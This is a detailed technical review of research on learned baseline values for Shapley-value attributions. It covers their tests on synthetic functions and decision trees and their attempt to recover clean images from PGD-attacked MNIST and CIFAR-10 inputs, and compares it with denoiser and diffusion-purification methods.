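The term $x_4x_5$ differs from zero only when both variables are 1. Setting either to 0 switches it off, so the correct baseline for both is 0. Ren and colleagues also assign 0 to $x_6$ and $x_7$, since the squared term is largest when both are 1. The sigmoid term takes more work:

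| $x_1x_2$ | $x_3$ | Number inside the sigmoid | Value of the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 1 | −4.5 | 0.01 |

Only the first row has a value above 0.5, and only one of the eight combinations of the three variables produces it. Ren and colleagues treat this rarest state as the active one and choose the baseline that turns it off, which is 0 for $x_1$ and $x_2$ and 1 for $x_3$.

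For a plain product, this rule gives the same answer as the theory. For the sigmoid it involves some judgement, because the term never reaches zero. In an example calculation that is not from the paper, the baselines of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0 and the two inputs are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Leaving aside the constant output at the baseline, the two inputs together have four nonzero interactions whether the baseline of $x_3$ is 0 or 1. The choice between the two baselines therefore depends on the total strength of the interactions, which is 0.98 with a baseline of 1 and 1.91 with a baseline of 0.

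So the baselines counted as correct rest on a preference for few and weak interactions, which is also what the method optimises. The test can therefore show whether the search finds the preferred baseline, but not whether the preference is right. The search could have failed, because the losses penalise only low-order interactions and estimate them from a sample of contexts.

Ren and colleagues also used ten functions that Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017) had collected for *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, which tested whether interacting variables can be found from a trained network's weights. The functions mix interactions of different orders and strengths, and some variables belong to several interactions. In nine of the ten, the variables originally ranged from −1 to 1. Ren and colleagues allowed each variable only two values, 0.001 and 0.999, because some of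 the formulas break down at exactly 0 or 1. This makes the problem easier because the search only has to choose between two values for each variable, whereas on the original range a term such as $x_7^2$ is smallest in the middle.

They could determine the correct baseline for 61 of the 92 variables. They left out variables that interact with nothing and variables whose interactions call for different baselines. The first function, for example, contains the terms $\pi^{x_1x_2}\sqrt{2x_3}$ and $\log(x_3+x_5)$. The square root calls for a low baseline for $x_3$, which brings it near zero, but the logarithm calls for a high one because it is most extreme when $x_3$ and $x_5$ are both low. These exclusions are reasonable because the test needs known answers, but they remove variables with conflicting baselines, which are probably the most common kind in an image classifier, where one pixel can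 contribute to many patterns.

The table gives the share of variables for which the search found the correct baseline, by loss function and starting value. Ren and colleagues penalised contexts of up to half the variables.

| Functions | Loss | Start at 0 | Start at 0.5 | Start at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 generated functions | $L_{\text{Shapley}}$ | 98.06% | 98.70% | 98.70% |
| 100 generated functions | $L_{\text{marginal}}$ | 98.06% | 98.14% | 98.14% |
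| Ten functions from Tsang and colleagues | $L_{\text{Shapley}}$ | 88.52% | 91.80% | 90.16% |
| Ten functions from Tsang and colleagues | $L_{\text{marginal}}$ | 86.89% | 91.80% | 90.16% |

The learned baselines clearly beat guessing the same value for every variable, although their accuracies look less impressive beside the scores for such guesses. Of the 217 variables in the 20 generated functions that Ren and colleagues print, 187 have the answer 0, so always answering 0 would score 86% on those. On the ten other functions, always choosing the low value would be right for 41 of the 61 variables, or 67%. The learned baselines beat both guesses even when the search started at 1 and most variables had to move to the opposite end, so a lucky starting point does not explain the result. Across three repeats with $L_{\text{Shapley}}$ on the generated functions, the accuracies had standard deviations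 of 0.1 percentage points or less.

On the functions from Tsang and colleagues, accuracy ranged from 86.89% to 91.80%, or from 53 to 56 correct variables. This difference is too small to rank the losses or the starting values. Ren and colleagues attribute the errors to a few functions that have no salient interactions. The losses provide little guidance when a function has no strong interactions to remove.

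The scoring is also lenient, since a learned value counts as correct if it is less than 0.5 away from the correct value. A value of 0.49 therefore passes for 0. This is enough to distinguish which end of the range the correct value is at, but a baseline that passes can still distort the interactions badly. For the product of five variables, a baseline of 0.49 leaves the order-five interaction with about 3.5% of the output, barely more than the 3% at 0.5.

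This leniency matters for recovering clean images because the tolerance is much larger than the perturbations in the experiment on attacked images. That experiment changed each pixel by at most 32/255 (about 0.13) on MNIST and 8/255 (about 0.03) on CIFAR-10. The tests on formulas include no attacked inputs, and a search could get a perfect score on them with an error several times larger than the perturbation to a pixel whose clean value it would have to recover.

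### From baselines to Shapley values

The next test checks whether the correct baseline gives the correct attributions. Ren and colleagues started from the Addition-Multiplication dataset, an earlier collection of functions that each add up products of variables. The correct baseline for all of them is zero, so a zero baseline would have scored perfectly. They therefore extended the dataset with subtractions and coefficients, which move some of the correct baseline values away from zero. For each function, they drew a random input in which each variable had a 70% chance of being 1.

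The baselines defined as optimal gave the correct Shapley value for 100% of the variables, compared with 82.88% for the zero baseline and 72.63% for the mean baseline. SHAP, a widely used method for estimating Shapley values, draws its baseline values at random from the data and gave the correct value for 81.25%.

The perfect score follows from the definitions. The answer key divides each interaction under the correct baseline equally among its variables, which by Harsanyi's theorem gives the Shapley values. Any baseline that matches the one used in the key must therefore score 100%. The other figures are more informative because they show how often a conventional baseline leads to a different attribution.

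One of the printed examples is

$$f(x) = -4.23\,x_1x_2x_4x_5x_6(x_7-0.63)x_8$$

at an input where every variable is 1. The output is −4.23 × 0.37, or about −1.565. With the correct baseline, 0.63 for $x_7$ and 0 for the others, the seven variables share this equally and get −0.2236 each. A zero baseline gives −0.6043 to $x_7$ and −0.1601 to each of the other six. To see why, multiply out the bracket. The function becomes a product of seven variables minus a product of six, and $x_7$ appears only in the first. It therefore bears its full share of the larger term and none of the correction. Both sets of scores add up to the same output, so checking the total would not reveal the difference.

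The choice of baseline can also reverse the sign of a score. For the term $-3.49(x_2-0.15)(x_5-0.78)$, with both variables at 1, the correct baseline gives $x_2$ a score of −0.3263 and the zero baseline gives it 0.9772. The same function contains the term $-4.52x_8$, with $x_8$ at 0. Ren and colleagues hold that $x_8$ should score zero because the term is zero, and they count the mean baseline's 2.26 as an error. But 2.26 correctly measures how much higher the output is with $x_8$ at 0 than with $x_8$ at 0.5. The usual justification for the Shapley value is a theorem that it is the only method with certain good properties. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that researchers can apply it to a model in many ways that give different scores, so the theorem doesn't single out one of them.

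The figure for SHAP should be treated with more caution than the others, for reasons the paper does not give. When a function only adds up products of different variables, its average output over independently drawn baselines equals its output at the average baseline. SHAP's random baselines should therefore give the same Shapley values and the same accuracy as a mean baseline of 0.7, but the reported accuracies differ by almost nine percentage points. A likely cause appears in the printed examples. For the term $-1.60(x_7-0.61)$ with $x_7$ at 1, baselines that average 0.7 should give a score of −1.60 × 0.3, or −0.48, but the printed score is −0.0037. Other simple terms in that example are too small by about the same factor, roughly 130. (The mean baseline in the printed examples is also 0.5, although Ren and colleagues describe it as 0.7.) The scores for the correct and zero baselines match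 hand calculations, so the comparison between those two is more reliable.

### Two decision trees for handwritten digits

Ren and colleagues then moved from short formulas to images, again using a model they built by hand. For each digit in MNIST, they averaged all the training images and constructed a decision tree, which makes a series of yes-or-no checks. In one version, the tree uses every pixel brighter than 0.5 in the average image. In the other, the pixel must also be brighter than 0.5 in the image being classified. The tree adds up the brightness of the pixels that pass, and a sigmoid turns the sum into a probability for the digit. The answer key divides the output equally among the pixels that pass and gives all others a score of zero.

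With the first tree, the learned baseline gave the correct Shapley value for 96.84% of pixels, against about 93% for the other baselines, a difference of about 30 pixels in a 784-pixel image. With the second tree, the learned baseline scored 90.87%, the zero and mean baselines 90.86%, and SHAP's sampled baseline 90.82%. The lead over the zero baseline is one pixel in about 13 images, which is negligible in practice. A Shapley value counted as correct if it was within 0.01 of the true value, a much stricter tolerance than the 0.5 used for baseline values.

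The formula for the second tree suggests why the baselines tied. (This argument, too, is not from the paper.) The tree's probability is $\mathrm{sigmoid}(40(\sum x_i - \beta))$, where the sum runs over the pixels that pass and $\beta$ is proportional to the number of bright pixels in the average image. The output that Ren and colleagues explain is the log-odds, which undo the sigmoid and leave

$$v(x) = 40\left(\sum x_i - \beta\right).$$

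This is a plain sum, so the pixels do not interact. If 80 white pixels pass and $\beta$ is 60, the output is 40 × 20 = 800. The key assigns 10 to each pixel, but each pixel adds 40 relative to a black baseline. If the experiment followed the formula as printed, the zero baseline would give wrong values for nearly all the pixels that matter. Its accuracy of about 91% would then come mostly from pixels that the tree does not use, which score zero under any baseline.

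The key also implies an unusual baseline. Shapley values add up to $v(x) - v(b)$, while the scores in the key add up to $v(x)$, so they can agree only if the log-odds at the baseline are zero. The tree then gives a probability of one half and favours neither answer. Such a baseline is neutral rather than simple, and some researchers prefer neutrality as the principle for choosing baselines. *A Baseline for Shapley Values* (2020) develops neutral baselines for multilayer perceptrons, the most basic kind of neural network, and reports that they explained predictions better than the standard choices on a synthetic dataset and a financial one. Since baselines chosen by either principle have done well on artificial data, success there gives little reason to prefer one principle over the other.

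### The masking ratio on real images

The formulas and trees are all hand-made, whereas the masking ratio $R$ comes from networks trained on real images. It counts the interactions that survive masking and the new ones that masking creates. The learned baseline had the lowest ratio on both data sets, but Ren and colleagues computed the ratio for only 20 images from MNIST and 20 from CIFAR-10. With so few images, the learned baseline's lead on CIFAR-10 is more convincing than its lead on MNIST, because the second-lowest ratio on CIFAR-10 is more than three times as high and the gap on MNIST is narrower. The mean baseline came second on MNIST and last on CIFAR-10, which suggests that a conventional baseline that suits one kind of image may not suit another.

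## The experiment on image classifiers and its distances

In *Learning Baseline Values for Shapley Values* (2021), an earlier version of *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States*, Ren, Chen and colleagues tried to use learned baselines to recover clean images from attacked ones on three image classifiers. The method removed about four fifths of the distance between the attacked image and the clean one on a small network for handwritten digits, about half on a larger network for the same digits, and only 7% on a network for colour photographs.

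Ren and colleagues expected the search to work because an earlier study led by Ren had found that attacks mainly create abnormal interactions between pairs of pixels in large contexts, where many other pixels have their actual values. A pair's interaction in a large context partly reflects those other pixels, so they link the finding to abnormal high-order interactions. Even if the search removes these interactions, it may not recover the clean input, because many other images lack them too.

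The experiment is a small part of the research. Ren and colleagues do not mention attacked images in the abstract of the published version.

### How the experiment worked

Ren and colleagues made the attacked images with PGD. They let the attack change each pixel by at most 32/255 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which is 32 and 8 brightness levels on the scale from 0 to 255 that ordinary image files use. The networks were LeNet and AlexNet for MNIST, and ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10. (AlexNet is a larger convolutional network than LeNet, originally designed for photographs.)

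They then initialised the baseline to $x_{adv}$ and ran the search with $L_{\text{marginal}}$. This loss penalises marginal benefits in small contexts and has no term for the distance to the clean input $x$. If the baseline moves towards $x$, it does so because that also weakens the marginal benefits.

The optimiser probably adjusted a separate value for each colour channel of each pixel in the CIFAR-10 search, because the single-colour blocks used in the attribution tests cannot reproduce the fine detail of $x_{adv}$. This would have given the search far more freedom than it had in those tests.

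### The distances on a common scale

The first two rows of the table come from the paper. The others are calculated from them, assuming that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and that both MNIST networks received 28-by-28 images.

| | LeNet, MNIST | AlexNet, MNIST | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 distance from attacked image to clean input | 2.33 | 2.53 | 1.19 |
| ℓ2 distance from learned baseline to clean input | 0.43 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
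| Fall in distance | 82% | 55% | 7% |
| Largest ℓ2 distance the attack could reach | 3.51 | 3.51 | 1.74 |
| Typical error per value before the search, in levels out of 255 | 21 | 23 | 5.5 |
| Typical error per value after the search | 4 | 10 | 5.1 |

An attack that may change each of $n$ values by at most $\varepsilon$ can reach an ℓ2 distance of $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$ by changing every value by the full $\varepsilon$. A digit has 784 values, so with $\varepsilon$ = 32/255 the maximum distance is 28 × 32/255, or 3.51. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so with $\varepsilon$ = 8/255 the maximum is 55.4 × 8/255, or 1.74. The typical error is the ℓ2 distance divided by $\sqrt{n}$, a root-mean-square average that gives large errors more weight than a plain average does.

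In these terms, the search on LeNet reduced an error of 21 brightness levels per pixel to about 4. On CIFAR-10 it improved each value by less than half a level. The attack on the photographs had a tighter limit, so they started closer to their clean originals than the digits did, but almost all of their error remained after the search.

The scale of the pixel values is an assumption. Many image networks standardise their inputs by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and distances measured after that step would be larger. The starting distances fit a scale from 0 to 1 quite well, though, at 66%, 72% and 68% of the largest possible values. Most pixels in an MNIST digit are black or white. If the attack keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, as is usual, it cannot darken a black pixel or brighten a white one, so I would expect roughly half of its changes to have no effect.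 Changing half of the pixels by 32/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 2.5, close to both MNIST figures.

AlexNet's input size is less certain. The original network took photographs of about 224 by 224 pixels, so researchers who use it for MNIST have to shrink the network or enlarge the digits. At 224 by 224, the attack could reach a distance of 28.1. The reported 2.53 is only 9% of that, which is very low for PGD. It is more likely that the input was small, or that Ren and colleagues measured the distance at the digits' original size.

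A 7% fall in ℓ2 distance is consistent with different changes to the individual values. If the search shrank every error equally, 93% of the perturbation is left at every pixel. Suppose instead that all the errors had the same size, and that the search corrected some values perfectly and left the rest alone. The ℓ2 distance is then proportional to the square root of the number of values still wrong. Since (1.11/1.19)² is 0.87, the search would have corrected 13% of the wrong values. The same calculation gives 79% for AlexNet and 97% for LeNet. Under both assumptions, the three results have the same order and the result on photographs is weak.

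### Differences between the networks

The most informative comparison is between LeNet and AlexNet, since both classified MNIST digits under the same attack limit. Their attacked images started at similar distances from the clean ones, but the baselines ended at 0.43 for LeNet and 1.15 for AlexNet. If the recovery came only from properties of handwritten digits, such as their large black backgrounds, the two results should have been closer. So the network probably affects where the search ends. But with only two networks and one pair of numbers for each, we can't tell whether AlexNet's size, its training or the progress of the optimiser made the difference.

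The gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10 could have several causes, because the images, the network, the attack limit and the number of values to learn all changed at once. The length of the search may also have mattered. When Ren and colleagues timed the method with the other loss, $L_{\text{Shapley}}$, they ran 200 epochs and optimised 100 randomly chosen pixels in each, so each pixel was optimised about 26 times on MNIST and 20 times on CIFAR-10. They counted this as convergence for that loss. If they used the same schedule for $L_{\text{marginal}}$ on attacked photographs, it may have been too short. A longer search might have brought the baseline closer to $x$, but it might also have moved it further away, because no part of the loss keeps the baseline near $x$.

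### How far the baseline moved

The distances to $x$ do not reveal how far the baseline travelled from its starting point. The triangle inequality, which states that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two together, gives only a range. For CIFAR-10 it is

$$1.19 - 1.11 \;\le\; \|b - x_{adv}\|_2 \;\le\; 1.19 + 1.11,$$

so the baseline moved by at least 0.08 and at most 2.30. At the lower end, it took a tiny step straight towards the clean input and stopped. At the upper end, it went past the clean input and came out on the far side, so that a pixel the attacker had brightened by 7 levels would now be about 6.5 levels too dark.

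Another, intermediate possibility is that the search removed the attacker's perturbation completely and added an unrelated change with an ℓ2 norm of 1.11, moving about 1.63 in total. This would look no better in the table than the tiny step, but it would probably do much more to restore the correct label. The tiny step leaves nearly the whole attack in the image, and image classifiers usually tolerate a small random change far better than an adversarial one of the same size.

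For the digits, the ranges are narrower relative to the attack. The baseline moved 1.90 to 2.76 on LeNet and 1.38 to 3.68 on AlexNet. Even the lower ends are large enough to rule out a search that hardly moved. The distance from $b$ to $x_{adv}$ for each network would give the third side of the triangle and show how much of the movement was towards the clean input.

### A success test in a different norm

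Ren and colleagues count a recovery as successful "to some extent" if

$$\|b - x\|_1 \le \|x_{adv} - x\|_1.$$

This is a weak requirement. A baseline that stays at $x_{adv}$ satisfies it, because the two sides are then equal. It also sets no minimum improvement, so a fall of 0.1% counts the same as a perfect recovery. The table's caption omits the qualification and states that the learned baselines "successfully recovered original samples".

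The test uses the ℓ1 norm, but the distances in the table are in ℓ2, so a baseline can look better in the table and still fail the test. For example, if the difference from the clean input changes from (3, 0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1, 1), the ℓ2 distance falls from 3 to 2 while the ℓ1 distance rises from 3 to 4.

Whether this could have happened in the experiment is possible to work out, at least in part. (The argument is not from the paper, and it again assumes pixel values from 0 to 1.) For any difference $d$ with $n$ entries, none larger than $\varepsilon$,

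$$\frac{\|d\|_2^2}{\varepsilon} \;\le\; \|d\|_1 \;\le\; \sqrt{n}\,\|d\|_2.$$

The left inequality holds because each $d_i^2$ is at most $\varepsilon|d_i|$. The right inequality holds for any difference, with equality when all entries have the same absolute value. The left inequality gives the smallest ℓ1 distance the attacked image could have had, and the right gives the largest the baseline could have had.

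| | Attacked image, smallest possible ℓ1 distance | Learned baseline, largest possible ℓ1 distance |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 43.3 | 12.0 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 51.0 | 32.2 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 45.1 | 61.5 |

Both MNIST results must have passed the test, since the baseline's worst case is better than the attack's best case. For AlexNet, this also depends on the small input size. The bounds hold for single images and for averages over several images.

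The published numbers do not establish that the CIFAR-10 photographs met the standard that Ren and colleagues set. The ℓ1 distance could have risen by as much as 36%, from 45.1 to 61.5, while the ℓ2 distance fell from 1.19 to 1.11. A rise that large is unlikely, because PGD tends to spread its changes over most of the image, which leaves little room to spread them further. But the 7% improvement in ℓ2 is so small that a modest change in how the errors are distributed would cancel it in ℓ1.

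### What the paper leaves out

Ren and colleagues give one pair of distances for each network, without the number of images or the spread of the results. If the distances are averages, very different outcomes could have produced them. With 20 photographs, for example, a fall of 0.08 in the average could mean that all 20 moved slightly closer to their originals, or that 12 moved closer by 0.2 and the other 8 moved away by 0.1. In the second case, the search would have made the result worse for 40% of the images. The large fall on LeNet is much harder to attribute to chance results on a few images, although the search could have failed on some images there too.

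The paper also does not specify which images entered the loss, which could determine the result if a clean copy of the attacked image was among them. It does not give the label that each network assigned to the learned baseline either, and without those labels readers cannot tell whether the recovered images undid the attack. A digit at a distance of 0.43 from its clean original probably has its original label back, but a photograph that still has most of its perturbation may well not.

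The experiment also doesn't measure the proposed mechanism directly. Ren and colleagues conclude that the search recovers images by removing abnormal high-order interactions, but the table contains only distances, and a baseline could approach the clean input for other reasons. A direct test would compare the interactions in $x$, $x_{adv}$ and $b$, all measured against one fixed reference such as a black image. If the explanation is right, the attacked image should have strong high-order interactions that the other two lack. The test would have to group pixels into a few regions to keep the number of interactions manageable. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, 2023) comes with code for a related analysis, which breaks a network's output into a small number of interactions and rewrites them as a simpler graph.

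### What simple methods might achieve

The paper also doesn't compare against a method that ignores the classifier. This matters most for MNIST, whose digits are almost pure black and white. An attack that changes each pixel by at most 32 levels can only turn black pixels very dark grey and white pixels very light grey. Rounding every pixel to the nearer of black and white restores them exactly, without any knowledge of the network or the attack.

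The difficulty is the grey pixels at the edges of the pen strokes, which rounding turns black or white as well. A rough estimate of their number is possible from the constants that researchers commonly use to standardise MNIST, a mean of 0.1307 and a standard deviation of 0.3081. The quantity $x_i(1-x_i)$ is zero for a black or white pixel, and averages 1/6 over greys spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its average over the data set is

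$$0.1307 - (0.1307^2 + 0.3081^2) \approx 0.0187.$$

Multiplying this by 784 pixels and dividing by 1/6 gives about 88 grey pixels per digit. Rounding evenly distributed grey values causes a root-mean-square error of 0.29 per pixel, so rounding 88 pixels produces an ℓ2 distance of about 2.7.

That is further from the clean digit than LeNet's attacked image was, even though rounding has restored nearly 700 of the 784 pixels perfectly. In ℓ1, however, the rounded image is closer. Its average error on a grey pixel is 0.25, for a total of about 22, while the attacked image was at least 43 away. Both figures for rounding are slightly higher once the attack has pushed some greys across the halfway mark. Plain rounding would therefore pass the success test that Ren and colleagues wrote down, but look like a failure in the norm they reported.

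A gentler rule does better in both norms. It sets pixels within 32 levels of black or white to that colour and leaves the rest unchanged. Most grey pixels keep the error the attack added. If that error is the full 32 levels on all 88 grey pixels, the ℓ2 distance is about 1.2.

By this estimate, the rule roughly matches the search on AlexNet, where the search reached 1.15 after probably hours of optimisation, but not on LeNet. To get down to 0.43 on LeNet, the search must also have restored much of the grey, unless the attack had barely changed it. The LeNet result is therefore the most interesting of the three, and the one for which it would be most useful to know which images were in the loss.

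Rounding does not work for photographs, whose pixels take values across the whole range, but smoothing might. Suppose that a defender replaces $x_{adv}$ with a blend of itself and a lightly blurred copy, with weight $t$ on the copy. Let $H$ be the ℓ2 distance between the clean photograph and its own blurred version. If the blur cancels the perturbation, and the perturbation is unrelated to the photograph's fine detail, the squared distance from the blend to the clean input is

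$$(1-t)^2(1.19)^2 + t^2H^2.$$

The first term is the part of the attack that is left, and the second is the damage from blurring. With $H = 3$, a change of about 14 levels per value, the best weight is 14% and the distance falls from 1.19 to 1.11, as in the experiment. A photograph with less fine detail would gain more. In practice, a light blur cancels only part of a perturbation, and PGD's changes depend on the image, so the real gain would be smaller for the same $H$. Measuring the real gain takes a few lines of code and would show whether the result on CIFAR-10 needs a learned baseline.

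## Other recovery methods: distance and correct classification

Ren and colleagues measured how close their recovered images came to the clean ones, but not how the networks then classified them. Researchers working on other recovery methods have often measured both. In those experiments, some recovered images came much closer to the clean input but kept the wrong label, while others regained the right label even though recovery moved them further from the clean input.

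### Measures beyond the usual norms

The mean squared error (MSE) is the squared ℓ2 distance divided by the number of pixel values. Engineers often convert it to the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for pixel values between 0 and 1 is

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}}$$

decibels. An error of 8/255 in every value gives a PSNR of about 30, and halving every error adds about 6. (For the learned baseline on CIFAR-10, the gain was 0.6.) For a given clean image, both measures rank candidates in the same order as the ℓ2 distance, so they can't reveal anything that it misses.

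The ℓ2 distance can be large for changes that people hardly notice. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, give the example of shifting a picture by one pixel. Researchers therefore also use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small windows at the same position in two images. For windows $a$ and $b$ it is

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)},$$

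where $\mu$ is a window's average brightness, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance of the two windows. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1. Brightening a picture evenly changes only the terms with $\mu$, whereas random noise with the same ℓ2 norm raises the variance without raising the covariance, and usually costs more.

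Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) is a distance between the features a trained network computes from the two images, with weights fitted to people's judgements of which images look alike. Lower values are better. Because LPIPS relies on a neural network, an adversarial perturbation can in principle distort it too.

Two more measures depend on what the attacked classifier does with the recovered image. Prediction agreement is the share of test images whose recovered and clean versions get the same label, which is label recovery measured over a whole test set. Attribution map agreement compares the regions that an attribution method highlights in the two versions, often by intersection over union (IoU). IoU is the area that both maps highlight divided by the area that at least one does. If each map highlights ten squares and they share five, the IoU is 5/15, or one third.

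### Training a denoiser to undo attacks

Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, scored recovery on pixels, predictions and attributions together. They trained a denoiser $D$, a neural network that estimates the clean image from the attacked one, $\hat x = D(x_{adv})$. Subtracting that estimate from the attacked image gives an estimate of the perturbation, $\hat\delta = x_{adv} - \hat x$.

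The obvious way to train such a network is to minimise the pixel error alone. Gong and colleagues added two terms for the labels:

$$\|\hat x - x\|_1 + \lambda\Big[\text{CE}\big(f(\hat x), f(x)\big) + \text{CE}\big(f(x+\hat\delta), f(x_{adv})\big)\Big].$$

CE is the cross-entropy, a measure of how much two sets of class probabilities differ, and $f$ is a classifier that stays fixed during training. The first CE term is small when $f$ classifies the recovered image like the clean one. The second is small when adding the estimated perturbation to the clean image has the same effect as the real attack. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the labels count relative to the pixels.

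For training data, they ran three kinds of attack on five networks, using ImageNet photographs. They used 37,500 of the 45,000 successful attacks for training and the rest for validation, and made another 28,000 for testing. They also cropped and padded the images or pasted parts of one image into another, but for the label terms they kept only the altered images that the classifier labelled as before.

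The table compares this method, called CDD-RED, with a denoiser trained only to reduce pixel error and with denoised smoothing, an earlier method that trains for pixel error and clean labels but not for the effect of the attack. The CIFAR-10 results use the same denoisers, which were trained on ImageNet.

| | Pixels only | Denoised smoothing | CDD-RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: ℓ2 distance to clean image | 9.32 | 19.19 | 13.04 |
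| ImageNet: clean label restored | 42.80% | 86.64% | 85.71% |
| ImageNet: estimated perturbation reproduces the attacked label | 71.97% | 72.47% | 80.43% |
| CIFAR-10: ℓ2 distance to clean image | 0.94 | 4.50 | 1.52 |
| CIFAR-10: clean label restored | 9.90% | 71.75% | 71.80% |
| CIFAR-10: estimated perturbation reproduces the attacked label | 92.55% | 89.70% | 99.55% |

On both data sets, the denoiser whose outputs were closest to the clean images restored the fewest correct labels. On ImageNet, denoised smoothing restored twice as many correct labels as that denoiser, although its outputs were about twice as far from the clean images.

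These methods differ in several ways, but Gong and colleagues also varied $\lambda$ alone. With $\lambda = 0$, the distance was 8.92 and the denoiser restored 47.61% of the labels. At 0.0125 the figures were 12.79 and 81.00%, and at 0.025, the value they chose, they were 13.04 and 85.71%. Doubling $\lambda$ again increased the distance to 14.85 without restoring more labels. So training the denoiser to restore labels makes its pixels somewhat less accurate, at least with this design.

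The share of restored labels can vary widely even when the distance from the clean images barely changes. In a test on four versions of PGD with different step sizes and starting points, the pixel-only denoiser's images ended 5.94 to 5.99 from the clean ones, but the share of labels it restored ranged from 40% to 61%.

On CIFAR-10, this denoiser's perturbation estimates reproduced the attacked label in 92.55% of cases, but subtracting them restored only 9.90% of the clean labels. A likely explanation, which is not from the paper, is that the attacks were stronger than necessary. The denoiser removes part of the perturbation and leaves the rest, and either part alone can be enough to fool the classifier. If all the attacks succeeded, each part alone fooled the classifier on at least 92.55 − 9.90 = 82.65% of the images.

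This matters for the learned baseline on CIFAR-10, which ended 1.11 from the clean image under an attack with the same per-pixel limit. The classifiers were different, so the denoiser's results don't predict which labels ResNet-20 would give. But those results make it unsafe to assume that an image at that distance from the clean one has regained its original label.

Gong and colleagues also restored labels while increasing the distance from the clean images. They ran PGD on the attacked images a second time, towards the true class. The average distance rose from 20.60 to 27.53, and the classifier gave the clean label to 99.80% of the results. The caption names CIFAR-10, but distances this large suggest bigger images, probably from ImageNet. This method requires knowing the true class in advance, so it is not practical for recovery. It also fails to identify the original attack, since the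 estimated perturbation reproduced the attacked label only 4.80% of the time.

The attributions came from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the image regions whose features most affect a class score. In one example, an attack changed the predicted label of a ptarmigan, a kind of grouse, to "shower curtain". The maps for CDD-RED's recovered image were closer to the true maps than those from the other two denoisers, and CDD-RED also had more high IoU scores over the whole test set. A pixel-only denoiser can thus leave both the label and the attribution map wrong.

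Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021) had a narrower aim in *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*. They trained networks to identify which attack produced an image and with what settings, without restoring the image. Their detectors relied partly on statistics of neighbouring pixels, which change even when people can't see the perturbation.

### Why direction matters more than distance

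Liu and Wei offer a geometric model that would explain these results. Near a clean image, they suppose, there are a few directions in which the classifier's scores change quickly, and the scores hardly change in any other direction. Let $u$ be such a direction, with length 1, and let $d$ be the difference from the clean image. The classifier then errs when

$$\langle d, u\rangle > \gamma,$$

where the left side is the length of the part of $d$ that points along $u$, and $\gamma$ is the distance to the class boundary in that direction. For differences of a fixed length, the ones that fool the classifier form a cap on a sphere.

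Suppose $\gamma = 0.4$ and the attack has length 1 along $u$ (the numbers are invented for illustration). A denoiser that halves the attack leaves the image at a distance of 0.5 from the clean input, all of it along $u$. This is still above 0.4, so the label stays wrong. Another method might leave an error of length 3, of which only 0.3 lies along $u$. That image is six times as far from the clean input but has the right label.

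To test the model, Liu and Wei computed an attack on each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They then gradually turned a perturbation of constant length from a random direction towards the attack, using 100 random directions per image. If the model is right, accuracy should drop suddenly when the perturbation enters the cap. For a typical image, accuracy fell from 75% to 25% within about a ninth of the range. The drop was more gradual for a small group of images so close to a class boundary that even random changes could push them across it. The model is therefore a good approximation for most of these images.

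Anyone with the images $x$, $x_{adv}$ and $b$ could calculate how much of a learned baseline's remaining error is still in the direction of the attack.

### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, a method that uses such a model to clean attacked images in two stages.

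The first stage adds random noise to the attacked image. After $t$ steps the image is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_{adv} + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows, so the picture fades while the noise gets stronger. In the denoising stage, the network estimates the noise in the current image, and the program subtracts part of it and usually adds a little fresh noise. It repeats this until it reaches a noise-free image, which goes to the classifier. Liu and Wei used 100 steps in each direction for CIFAR-10 and 150 for ImageNet.

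*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that too little noise leaves the perturbation in place and too much removes the content of the picture. With enough noise, attacked and clean images become almost impossible to tell apart. A good model then turns both into realistic pictures, but these may belong to a different class than the original. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, call this purification error and point out that the theory behind DiffPure does not rule it out.

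Liu and Wei tested the assumption that purification works by moving the attacked image back towards the clean one. They attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD, allowing changes of up to 8/255, and compared the attacked images with the clean originals before and after purification.

| Version of the diffusion model | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random noise in both stages | 1.077 → 3.641 | 0.031 → 0.316 | 0.965 → 0.796 |
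| Denoising stage only | 1.149 → 3.078 | 0.031 → 0.270 | 0.965 → 0.837 |
| Deterministic denoising | 1.080 → 2.810 | 0.031 → 0.242 | 0.964 → 0.869 |

All three versions moved the images further from the clean originals in both norms and made them less similar in structure. With the standard version, the ℓ2 distance more than tripled, and on ImageNet, under a different attack, it rose from 3.54 to 17.71. The classifier still labelled 71.9% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly with the standard version, but this figure falls sharply when the attacker knows the random noise.

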